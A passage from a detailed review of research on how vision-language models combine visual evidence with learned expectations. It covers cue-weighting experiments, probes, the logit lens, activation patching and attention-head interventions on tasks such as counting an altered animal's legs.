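Adding s_T and s_V directly would count the expectation twice. Barua and colleagues then allow each source to have its own weight:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V stay the same for every question in a dataset, so reliability affects the result through the evidence terms. If blur makes the sky's colour harder to identify, e_V moves towards zero and the image has less influence.

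Barua and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on 2,765 questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They used six levels of blur for each image and six levels of word replacement for each passage, from none of the words to all of them, which gave 36 combinations per question. They fitted the weights using the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers to new questions in the 25 in which both were.

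The models' preferences shifted gradually towards whichever source was in better condition. The equation predicted these shifts well, accounting for 80% to 86% of the variation in s_J (R²) for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. The table compares the equation with four alternatives.

| Rule for predicting s_J | R² across the four models |
|---|---|
| Follow whichever source gives the more confident answer | 0.45–0.61 |
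| Add the evidence without weights | 0.48–0.72 |
| Add the evidence with a weight for each source | 0.69–0.86 |
| Also let each source change the effect of the other | 0.69–0.86 |
| Also fit a weight for the expectation and a constant | 0.69–0.87 |

The rule that follows the more confident source predicts worst, so the models weren't just ignoring the other source. Weighting the sources improves the predictions considerably, and more complicated rules add almost nothing.

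Barua and colleagues also degraded the inputs in new ways, blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to make them less conclusive. One passage about a skier first named the brand on the skis, then mentioned a well-known French brand, and finally gave no information about the brand. Weights fitted to the earlier blurred images and scrambled passages predicted the new answers almost as well as weights refitted to the new answers, with R² at most 0.021 lower. A model's weights therefore seem fairly stable for a given kind of question.

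The measurements are log-odds, not the answers a user would see. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choices agreed with the sign of s_J in 75% to 82% of cases.

### How text can win with less weight

Stronger evidence can outweigh a bias in the other direction. On real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.675 times the weight of vision, but the average evidence from text was 2.88 times as strong. An example with these ratios is e_T = 5.76, e_V = −2, β_T = 0.675, β_V = 1 and π₀ = 0. Then:

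s_J = 0.675 × 5.76 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = 3.89 − 2 = +1.89

The result is positive, so the model favours the text's answer by odds of about 6.6 to 1. With equal weights, the odds would have been about 43 to 1, so the extra weight on vision reduced the text's advantage but did not reverse it.

If scrambling part of the passage lowered e_T to 2.5, the sum would be 1.69 − 2 = −0.31, and the model would favour the image. A model can therefore appear to rely more on text in one test and more on images in another, even though the weights it gives to text and images are the same in both.

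Qwen3.5-4B's results across the three datasets fit this explanation. It gave vision more weight than text in all three, but leaned towards the image only for scanned documents, where the text was stronger by the smallest margin. Mild blur reversed that preference, presumably because it made the print illegible.

Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger textual evidence. This explanation is plausible for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which gave vision more weight on every dataset, but less complete for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave text up to 1.45 times the weight of vision. Barua and colleagues also didn't fit the equation to the models that Deng and colleagues tested.

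Another difficulty is that e_T measures how far the passage moves the model's answer when there is no image, not how trustworthy the passage is. A model whose answers followed any text it was given would have a large e_T, and the equation would count this as strong evidence instead of a high weight. The equation can therefore show that a model doesn't give text extra weight when an image contradicts it, but not that the text was reliable enough to justify its effect on the answer.

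The experiment also provides little evidence about five-legged dogs, because it doesn't manipulate stored knowledge. The researchers supply the passage as evidence, whereas the expectation that dogs have four legs comes from training. The only expectation in the equation is π₀, the model's preference between two answers before it has a passage or an image. For a question such as "What is the invoice number?", a model has no good reason to expect either answer. When Barua and colleagues fitted a separate weight for π₀, it was close to 1 in three models and between 0.53 and 0.66 in Qwen3.5-4B, so this model gave its expectations too little weight. But this result may not hold for an expectation as strong as the one about dogs' legs.

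### Blending or switching

When the answer is a number, a model can compromise between expectation and evidence, as people did when judging the ridge, instead of having to choose one as it does with the colour of the sky. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested six open-weight models on such a task. A picture showed a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, and a sentence gave the marker's position, either exactly or as a range. Xie and Alanwar varied the marker's blur and the range's width, with six levels of each. On conflict trials, the picture and the sentence disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10.

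They measured each model's errors with the picture alone, used those errors to calculate how much weight an ideal observer would put on the picture, and compared this with the weight the model actually put on it. A slope of 1 means the model's weight changes as much as it should when reliability changes, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't change at all.

| Model | Slope, if every value in the stated range is equally likely | Slope, if values near the middle are likelier |
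|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models put more weight on the picture when it was relatively more reliable, but most adjusted much less than the ideal observer. The size of this gap depends on how we interpret the sentence. "Between 0.3 and 0.5" doesn't suggest that 0.4 is more likely than 0.31, so the lower slopes are probably the fairer comparison.

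The averages also don't show how the models reached their answers. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A weight of 0.3 on the picture often meant that the model answered from the sentence on most trials and from the ruler on the others. This differs from the blending that Ernst and Banks found in people.

Xie and Alanwar's result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Barua and colleagues, whose models did not simply follow one source, because the two experiments measured different things. Evidence from both sources could gradually change the probabilities of two candidate answers, say 0.40 from the sentence and 0.48 from the picture, without ever making their average, 0.44, likely. A model that always outputs the most probable answer would then print one of the two numbers, even though both sources had affected the choice.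 Xie and Alanwar recorded only the printed answers, so their data don't test this explanation.

Very weak evidence had almost no effect on five of the models. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made positions much harder to read, these models gave the picture average weights of 0.00 to 0.07, while the ideal weights were 0.02 to 0.20.

Other models have the opposite problem. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced BayesBench, a set of tasks in which models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. One task asks for the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path, given as a picture, a written description or both. GPT-5 Mini's errors were about 20 times as large with the picture as with the description. Because ideal weights fall with the square of the error, the picture should have received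 only about 1/400 of the description's weight. But the picture still affected GPT-5 Mini's answers when both were given, making them less accurate than they could have been with the description alone.

Llama-4 Maverick's estimates from text and image together were more accurate than the best linear combination of its estimates from each alone. Ma and colleagues could predict its combined answers better with a model that allowed more complicated relationships between the two sources than a weighted sum does. A weighted sum is therefore a good approximation for some models and tasks, but not for all.

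### When the expectation comes from experience

BayesBench also tests expectations directly, but ones that models learn during the experiment. The lengths or positions in each session fall within a limited range, and the prompt includes the model's earlier trials, so a model can learn what values to expect. People in similar experiments give answers that are too close to the middle of the range, and so did Llama-4 Maverick when it estimated the ratio of two lines' lengths.

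Ma and colleagues estimated how much weight each of nine models gave to this expectation. They then made changes that should increase that weight, such as blurring the pictures, showing more earlier trials or stating the range of recent values. For each change, a model scored +1 if the weight rose or stayed the same, −1 if it fell, and 0 if the model almost completely ignored the current picture. With five changes in each of three tasks, the highest possible total was 15.

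All nine models had positive totals, from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini. This suggests that expectations have more influence when the current evidence is weaker, as they do in people. But the score records only the direction of each change, and it counts the absence of change as a success. GPT-5 Mini's high total also shows that a model can adjust in the right direction and still rely too much on a poor source.

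These expectations come from only a few trials. To test lifelong expectations, or their equivalent in a VLM, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple and a stop sign green, for example. They then reduced the colour saturation of each photograph in steps. At each step they asked for the object's colour twice, once naming it (as a banana, say) and once calling it only an "object". If the word "banana" strengthens the expectation of yellow, naming the object should make the answer "purple" less likely.

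On the full-colour photographs, naming the object lowered the probability of the visible colour by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the model. The effect was clearly different from zero in five of the six models. Naming objects that have no usual colour, such as cars and umbrellas, either made no difference or raised the probability slightly. This makes it unlikely that naming an object simply distracts the models.

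As the colour faded, the effect of the name stayed about the same in absolute terms, between 0.02 and 0.09. But the probability of the visible colour fell, so the effect became a larger share of that probability. In five models, this share rose from 6–12% at full colour to 10–36% at the fourth level of fading. InternVL3.5-8B was the exception.

An expectation of constant strength can produce this pattern when the evidence against it weakens. Suppose naming the banana always lowers the log-odds of "purple" by 0.3. If the probability of "purple" starts at 70%, it falls to about 63%, a loss of roughly a tenth. If faded colour has already reduced it to 30%, it falls to about 24%, a loss of roughly a fifth. The absolute changes are almost equal, but the relative change doubles.

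Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the original question, but it measures only the extra effect of naming the object. A model can recognise the banana from its shape and expect yellow even when the question refers only to an "object". CounterCount found that replacing an animal's name with a general word barely changed the errors about body parts, so comparing questions with and without the name probably misses much of the effect of expectation.

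Xie and Alanwar also tried to calculate how an ideal observer would answer. They used each model's answer to "What color is a banana?" as its expectation and its answer about the unnamed object as the visual evidence. When they tested this method on objects with no usual colour, for which the expectation should make no difference, the predicted probabilities were wrong by up to 0.32, several times the effect they wanted to explain. They therefore reported only the difference between the two questions. Their results show that the influence of colour knowledge changes in the right direction, but not whether models give it the right weight.

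### Reliability now and usefulness in training

Training may also determine whether a model uses a source at all. Xie and Alanwar studied this in simulated robots controlled by models that receive camera images and a written instruction. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so the robot needed the instruction to know what to do. In another, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the robot could tell what to do from the scene alone.

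They then gave the robots instructions that conflicted with the usual task for the scene. The model OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction 97% of the time if it had needed instructions to identify the task during training, but at most 1% of the time if the scene had always been enough. The instructions were equally legible in both cases. A second model, π0.5, followed them 97% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second, so the size of the effect depends on how developers train the model.

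Something similar could happen with leg counts. In ordinary photographs, a model that has recognised a dog gains almost nothing by counting its legs, so training does little to make it use the visible number. This would explain errors on clear pictures even if the model doesn't misjudge how clear they are. But the robot experiments don't establish that redundancy in training is the cause. When Xie and Alanwar added to every training image a coloured square that identified the task, the model still relied on the instruction, probably because it could already use instructions before this training.

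### Why clear pictures are the harder case

The models' answers changed gradually, which is the most human-like result in these experiments. Blur, missing words and faded colour generally reduced the influence of the source they affected, although often by less than they should have. People sometimes fall short of the ideal too, so the shortfall alone doesn't distinguish the models from people.

VLMs make expectation-driven mistakes on sharp images with no time limit, even though people given the same images are nearly always right. People make many such mistakes when a picture appears for a fraction of a second or the light is poor.

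One possible reason is that a picture can be clear to a person and still give a model poor evidence. Colour may be easier for a VLM to extract than number. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, models named the altered colour in 64% to 79% of the photographs with full colour, whereas the models that Vo and colleagues tested counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2% of the time. This comparison is rough because the models and images differed. But if a VLM extracts only weak evidence about the number of legs, it could combine that evidence correctly with its expectation and still answer "four". The method that Barua and colleagues used can't easily test this, because a picture can't show the legs without also showing the dog that triggers the expectation.

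## Is the visual evidence lost, or encoded and outvoted?

When a VLM says that a clearly pictured five-legged dog has four legs, the information about the fifth leg may have been lost before an answer formed (perception failure), or it may have reached the language model and been overridden by the expectation that dogs have four legs (arbitration failure).

The two hypotheses predict different patterns in a model's activations. If perception fails, the activations should contain less information about the altered detail when the model answers wrongly than when it answers correctly. If arbitration fails, they should contain about the same amount in both cases, and a difference should appear only where the answer supported by the image competes with the one the model has learned to expect.

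Li and colleagues also give a behavioural reason to doubt that failure to perceive the image explains everything. They showed a model a picture of a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image and asked what colour the outside of a watermelon is. It answered "red". A model that falls back on its expectations because it can't make out the picture should have answered "green".

### Reading a model's activations

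A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If h is the activation vector at one layer, a probe for the colour blue calculates

P(blue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The term w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers leave the VLM unchanged and choose the weights w and the constant b that best separate blue objects from others in a set of training pictures. They then test the probe on new pictures.

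Papers often report probe results as an AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen blue object than to a randomly chosen object of another colour. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to the activation vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a logit for every token at that layer, so researchers can compare the logits for "blue" and "yellow" from one layer to the next.

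A probe can detect information in forms that the rest of the model never uses. The logit lens detects only information already in the form the output requires, so it can miss information that later layers would convert to that form.

### Blue bananas in ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used both methods on ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters. Their pictures came from the Visual-Counterfact dataset and included 493 objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. They applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer, compared the visual answer with the prior answer, and recorded the crossover, the first layer at which the visual answer took a stable lead.

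They took the highest logit among six written forms of each answer, such as "blue" and "Blue". In the model BLIP-2, the visual answer ranked about 170th in the vocabulary when they checked one form and about third when they checked all six.

The table shows five of the models. The last two columns give the average probability that a probe assigned to the visible colour, using activations from a tenth of the way through the network.

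| Model | Crossover, as share of depth | Pictures where the visual answer won | Probe, when the visual answer won | Probe, when the prior answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 0.892 | 0.915 |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 82% | 0.517 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71% | 75% | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| InternVL2 | 66% | 58% | 0.958 | 0.961 |

The probes' AUC was above 0.86 at this early depth in all seven smaller models, and about 0.99 or higher halfway through the model. The probes were almost equally confident in the visible colour whether the model went on to favour the visual answer or the prior answer. This is the study's best evidence for arbitration failure, because if the colour had been weakly encoded, the probes should have been less confident when the model favoured the prior answer.

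Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's activations for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one. The average distance when the visual answer won was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when the prior answer won, and the difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models. But distance is a crude measure of encoding because it includes every difference between the two sets of activations, even those that don't help to identify the colour. Its scale also depends on the model, with an average of 3.8 in LLaVA-Next and 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus. We can therefore conclude little from the finding that models with larger distances were not reliably more successful (rank correlation ρ = 0.198 across seven models).

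The gap between the two answers' logits at the final layer did predict which models succeeded most often (ρ = 0.847). But a model counted as successful on a picture if the visual answer had the higher logit at that layer, so models with a larger average gap will almost inevitably succeed more often. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about what causes success.

The researchers tested causation with activation patching, which replaces a model's activations on one input with those recorded on another. They recorded each model's activations on the yellow banana, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis, and copied them into a run on the blue banana. Replacing the activations across the whole sequence changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the visual answer to the prior answer in the nine models tested. Replacing only those at the image tokens had most of this effect, while replacing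 only those at the text tokens had almost none. Replacing only those at the last position changed at most 1% of outputs.

This confirms that the answer depends on information in the image tokens at that layer. It is weaker evidence about how the model resolves conflicts between the image and learned expectations, because "yellow" is also the correct description of the yellow banana. The patch in effect swaps one picture for another partway through the network, so even a model that always reported the color shown would switch its answer.

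Every model also gave the visual answer in most of the colour conflicts, and larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL gave it more often. These pictures are therefore much easier for VLMs than pictures of animals with altered leg counts, and the findings about colour may not apply to leg counts.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct the remaining errors by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector was the average difference between activations for altered and ordinary pictures. The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2, where a more selective version of the method corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Steering worked best in early layers and did almost nothing at InternVL2's crossover. These gains are disappointing if the right answer is present and only needs a push, but a vector averaged over objects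 of many colours is unlikely to push a model towards a particular colour, such as blue.

### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

A probe can succeed where the model fails simply because it uses a different cut-off. Suppose the model's log-odds of "five" against "four" legs are −5 for every ordinary dog and −4 for every five-legged one. The model answers "four" each time, because the log-odds never rise above zero. A probe can place its cut-off at −4.5 and classify every picture correctly. The information about the extra leg is present and affects the log-odds, but by far too little to change the answer.

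In signal detection terms, the probe measures sensitivity, while the model's answer also depends on its criterion. A high probe score therefore doesn't mean that the model had already reached the right answer at an earlier layer.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found clear examples of a model encoding visual evidence but failing to use it in its answers. They made simulated street scenes that differed in one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. With the truck five metres away, InternVL3.5's answers were close to chance, but a probe on the last token position of its final layer identified the blinker almost perfectly. Only the unembedding comes after that point, so no later layer could have lost the information.

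To check whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers can change that information and see whether the model's output changes. Theodoridis and colleagues added the probes' weights to the activations, or subtracted them, while models described a scene. In their examples, a pedestrian disappeared from one description, one person became two in another, and a truck's left blinker became its right. The rest of each description stayed largely accurate. These models therefore use the directions that the probes found, at least when the change is large enough.

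In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about. On 83 images chosen because blurring barely affected one model's output, probes on six models' encoders could tell blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the images. These results are harder to interpret because detecting blur is not the same as detecting the answer. A model may also be right to keep the same answer, since blurring a chair doesn't change what the object is.

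A model can also use visual information in reverse. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that probes could recover depth from a model's activations while the model's answers about depth were worse than chance. If the information had been absent or too weak, the answers should have been no worse than chance.

### Is the fifth leg encoded?

Li and colleagues tested whether the visual evidence survives in a model's activations. They trained an image generator to reconstruct ordinary photographs using only the image tokens from a VLM's final layer, then gave it the tokens for altered animals from VLMBias. The generator had never been trained on altered animals, so if the tokens had lost the extra leg, it should have drawn the usual number. Two people counted the legs in the reconstructions and found the altered number in 93.4% to 97.8% of them, depending on the VLM, although the VLMs themselves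 answered almost none of the questions about the number of legs correctly.

Any visual detail in the image tokens at the final layer must have passed through earlier layers, where the last position could have attended to it. This is strong evidence that the detail survives in the language model, even though the final-layer tokens themselves come too late to influence the answer.

Visual detail preserved in a model's image tokens is only limited evidence that the model has counted the legs of a five-legged dog. A photograph of the dog also contains the information needed to work out the number, but someone still has to count. The tokens could preserve five leg-shaped regions in the right places without any activation that represents "five". The failure would then occur after the model perceives the legs but before it can weigh a visual answer against the expected "four", because it would not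 have computed a visual answer.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained probes to read a count from 1 to 9 at the last position, where the model's answer forms. They applied the probes to errors in which Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected count instead of the correct one. In 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, the probes assigned the correct count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. In those cases, the last position seems to have contained the correct count before the expected one replaced it.

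That leaves half of the smaller model's errors, and over a third of the larger one's, without a strong trace of the right count. The errors that did show a strong trace are also uncertain evidence, because Zhou and colleagues used small neural networks as probes. These can calculate things that a linear probe can't, so some of the counting may have happened in the probe. Each error also had several chances to qualify, since the right count had to stand out at only one of several layers.

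Zhou and colleagues then measured how much the altered detail affected the output, using 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. They replaced the last position's final activations for the ordinary picture with those for the altered one, which raised the log-odds of the new count against the usual one by an average of only 0.30. This is the alteration's full effect on the answer, because only the unembedding follows. In Bayesian terms, a plainly visible change in the number of legs multiplied the odds of the new count by about 1.35.

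Such a small effect could come from weak evidence or from strong evidence that the model underweights. The reconstructions are evidence against a loss of detail in the encoder, and the probes suggest that in at least some of the errors, the model had worked out the count and then underweighted it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) further supports arbitration by showing that removing a few attention heads can switch a model from the prior answer to the visual one, though the prompts asked for prior knowledge.

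### Where evidence does disappear

Theodoridis and colleagues also found real perception failures. They tested six small VLMs, including two versions of one model, on objects 5 to 50 metres from the camera. Probes could detect a pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 metres away but less well beyond that. At 20 metres or more, the encoders kept too little information to show which of a truck's blinkers was on.

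A pedestrian's walking direction was difficult to determine even at close range. In two of the models, probes that received the left and right halves of the image separately found some information about it in the encoder's activations at five metres. This information faded in later layers, and probes could never reliably read the direction from activations averaged over the whole image. Steering with the probes' weights also failed to change the direction in the models' descriptions. For this kind of question, there was little visual evidence for an expectation to override.

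Other studies place the losses at different stages. According to *Seeing without Looking* (2026), differences between regions of an image fade in the deeper layers of the encoder. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the positions of points on a chart perfectly from the encoders of three models, but less accurately from their language models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) finds that information about object outlines builds up through the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

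A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, however, because the result also depends on which parts of the image are probed and how. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test of whether an encoder recorded which colour belonged to which shape. A probe that averaged over the whole image did poorly on cluttered scenes, but one that first selected the relevant patches recovered the pairings from the same encoder.

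### Attributing individual errors

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many of a model's errors have each cause. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 ordinary photographs. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering each object and checked whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. A classifier combined these rankings across layers. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object.

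Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. In these models, image tokens come before the question and can't use information from it, so the question's wording could not have supplied the evidence.

The probes sometimes detect evidence that isn't there, which would make these figures too high. Veikherman and colleagues correct for this with an upper limit on the share of errors in which the evidence is missing:

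share missing ≤ (share of errors where the probes find nothing) / (how often they find nothing when evidence is missing)

To estimate the largest share of errors that could involve missing visual evidence, divide the rate at which the probes find nothing in errors by the rate at which they find nothing when the evidence is missing. The second rate is unknown, so the calculation uses the rate measured after random noise has partly hidden the object and assumes that it is no higher than the unknown rate. For LLaVA, the probes found nothing in 15.6% of errors, and the published limit implies a rate of about 69% with noise. If the assumption holds, at most 15.6/69, or about 23%, of LLaVA's errors involve missing evidence. The limit for Qwen is 39%.

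As a further test, Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. We would expect this difference if the probes detect something useful. But about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, and the probes must have missed usable evidence in some of the others.

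These estimates don't show how often expectations cause errors. In ordinary photographs, the right answer is usually the expected one, and a model can ignore visual evidence for other reasons. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models neglect fine visual detail when they have no word for it. This may explain why some evidence goes unused, but it is unlikely to explain the errors about legs and bananas, since "five" and "blue" are common words. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) distinguishes perception failure, evidence that is encoded but disconnected from the answer, and evidence that a prior overrides.

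Some errors also come from a lack of knowledge. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers aren't visible in the image, such as where a pictured moth is native. They first checked whether the model recognised the subject, by asking whether it was a pale tussock moth and then suggesting three wrong names. If the model passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked it again with the moth's name included.

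Across two datasets, four models failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases. In 37% to 64%, they recognised it but answered wrongly even when given its name. In another 13% to 21%, they recognised it but answered correctly only when given its name, so they could identify the subject and state the fact but did not connect the two. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that their labels describe how a model behaves in these tests and do not establish the cause of each error.

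Li and colleagues tested whether models can control their use of an image. They asked six models each question twice, once telling them to consider only the image and once telling them to ignore it. On average, the models favoured the right answer both times for only 14.7% of the examples. When a sentence stating the same unusual fact replaced the image, this rose to 43.4%.

Almost all of the difference between pictures and sentences came from how often models followed the evidence. Models could ignore a picture about as well as a sentence (68.9% and 69.5%), but they followed the picture only 45.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the sentence. The sentence states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the picture, so weaker evidence could explain much of this gap. But Li and colleagues also found a vector that controls how much a model relies on the image. Setting it directly,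 with no instruction in the prompt, raised the score for pictures from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random vector lowered it to 5.9%. So at least some of the visual evidence was available, but the models did not use it when told to.

### Comparison with people who say they saw nothing

Like a VLM that answers "four", people can have information that they leave out of a direct report. In the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, people who denied noticing an unexpected object could still do better than chance on a follow-up question about it.

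The sensitivities are very different, however. The highest d' among people who said "no" was 0.82. The colour probes typically reach an AUC of 0.99, which corresponds to a d' of about 3.3 if we assume Gaussian distributions of equal width. But this doesn't mean that VLMs have more hidden knowledge than people. The people had to answer the follow-up question themselves, whereas a probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on the model's activations and the correct answers. A fairer human equivalent would be a classifier trained on brain recordings.

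Asking the VLM again in a different way is the fairer equivalent of the follow-up question. Some tests did this by adding worked examples or asking for a description instead of a multiple-choice answer. Their results show that the model itself can use the information, which a probe can't establish.

The situations also differ. Nartker and colleagues' participants were busy with another task when the object appeared, and they had to answer from memory after it had gone. A VLM has the whole image while it answers, and the question is about the part that has changed.

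People who miss an unexpected object also say they noticed nothing, whereas a VLM gives a specific wrong answer. In this respect, the VLM is more like Bruner and Postman's students who complained that the symbols on a trick card were upside down but still named the wrong suit.

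## Attention and the removal of attention heads

A model that has encoded a dog's fifth leg may still answer "four" if its attention heads carry too little of that information to the last position, where the answer forms. Researchers have therefore measured how much attention goes to the relevant part of a picture, and have altered or removed heads to see whether the answer changes.

### What an attention weight measures

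An attention head compares a query vector from the last position with a key vector from every position in the sequence. Each comparison gives a score, and softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results. A token's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its value vector. Suppose one image token has a weight of 60% and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 10% and a value vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.06 and 0.2, so the second token contributes over three times as much with a sixth of the weight.

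Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied "sinks", which are image tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the question. In four of their ten models, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the heads' output. Editing the keys to stop the sinks attracting attention changed accuracy by at most three points. In the three Gemma-4 models, however, the sinks did influence the output. An earlier paper, *See What You Are Told* (2025), also found that blocking such tokens had little effect.

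A large contribution from an attention head may not affect the model's answer, because the head may raise the logits of "five" and "four" equally, or another head may supply the same information.

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions before VLMs became common. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that such results don't fully rule out attention as an explanation.

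In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs are more often right when their attention is concentrated in one part of the image. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation between concentration and correctness was almost exactly zero. However, concentration measures how focused attention is, not whether it is on the relevant part of the image. Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking any 30% of an image would probably lower accuracy somewhat, so these drops are only moderate evidence that the models attended to the important patches.

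### Attention to the counted parts

CounterCount allows a more direct test because people marked the parts to be counted in each picture. Alzahrani and colleagues measured the attention from the last position to those parts, averaged over heads and layers and divided by the number of image tokens the parts covered. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts received 35.2% more attention on the counterfactual images the model got right than on those it got wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, they received 19.6% more.

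This fits the idea that models neglect evidence they have encoded, but the difference could have other causes. Models made more errors when a part had been removed, and an empty space where an ear should be may attract less attention than an extra ear. Starting to count may also make a model attend more to the parts.

Alzahrani and colleagues therefore directly increased attention to the marked image tokens in 14 open-weight models. They added the logarithm of 2 or 3 to those tokens' attention scores, which doubles or triples their weights relative to all the others. If the legs receive 10% of a head's attention, tripling their relative weight raises their share to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. They did this in the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that best distinguished the marked parts from the rest of the image, and in half the settings they also blocked attention to the other image tokens.

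With the best setting for each model, average accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 3.3 points and the share of answers matching the prior fell by 4.0 points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points in Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The models originally got about half of these images wrong, so the change corrected roughly one error in fifteen.

Choosing the best of 12 settings also inflates the gains, as Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge by calling them an upper bound. Suppose a setting changes 5% of the answers, and each changed answer is equally likely to become right or wrong. With 554 images, accuracy would typically move about one point up or down, and the best of 12 independent settings would gain about 1.5 points on average. An average gain of 3.3 points is probably more than luck, but the smallest gains could easily be luck.

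It is also unclear whether the choice of heads mattered. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared 12 ways of choosing 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B based on where the heads attend. They forced the chosen heads to attend either to the part of the image with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one. None of the 12 sets affected the model's answer more than random heads from the same layers.

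Kadir and Sonntag got a different result when they blocked the heads from attending to the image at all. For two of the sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, whereas blocking random heads made almost no difference. A head can pass on information when researchers force it to, even if the model doesn't normally depend on it. They used a much stronger push than the one in CounterCount, so their result doesn't refute the CounterCount gains, but it does mean the gains are better evidence that the visual information was available than that the chosen heads caused the errors.

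Attention weights sum to 1, so increasing attention to some tokens reduces attention to others. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) proposes that models answer "yes" too readily more because too much attention goes to system tokens than because too little goes to the image. If something similar applies to counting, part of the improvement could come from reducing attention to other tokens.

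### Heads that favour the picture or stored knowledge

Researchers can look for heads that push the output towards one answer, rather than starting from where heads attend. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, using pictures of strange scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. They gave LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B the start of a sentence, "The wolf is howling at the", with and without the picture.

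LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture, but with the picture it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%. For each model, Ortu and colleagues kept over 430 examples in which the model favored the common-knowledge answer without the picture. Adding the picture cut the share of common-knowledge answers to 27% in LLaVA-NeXT and 24% in Gemma3. The picture usually overrode what the models knew, which is the right outcome if the sentence is meant to describe the picture.

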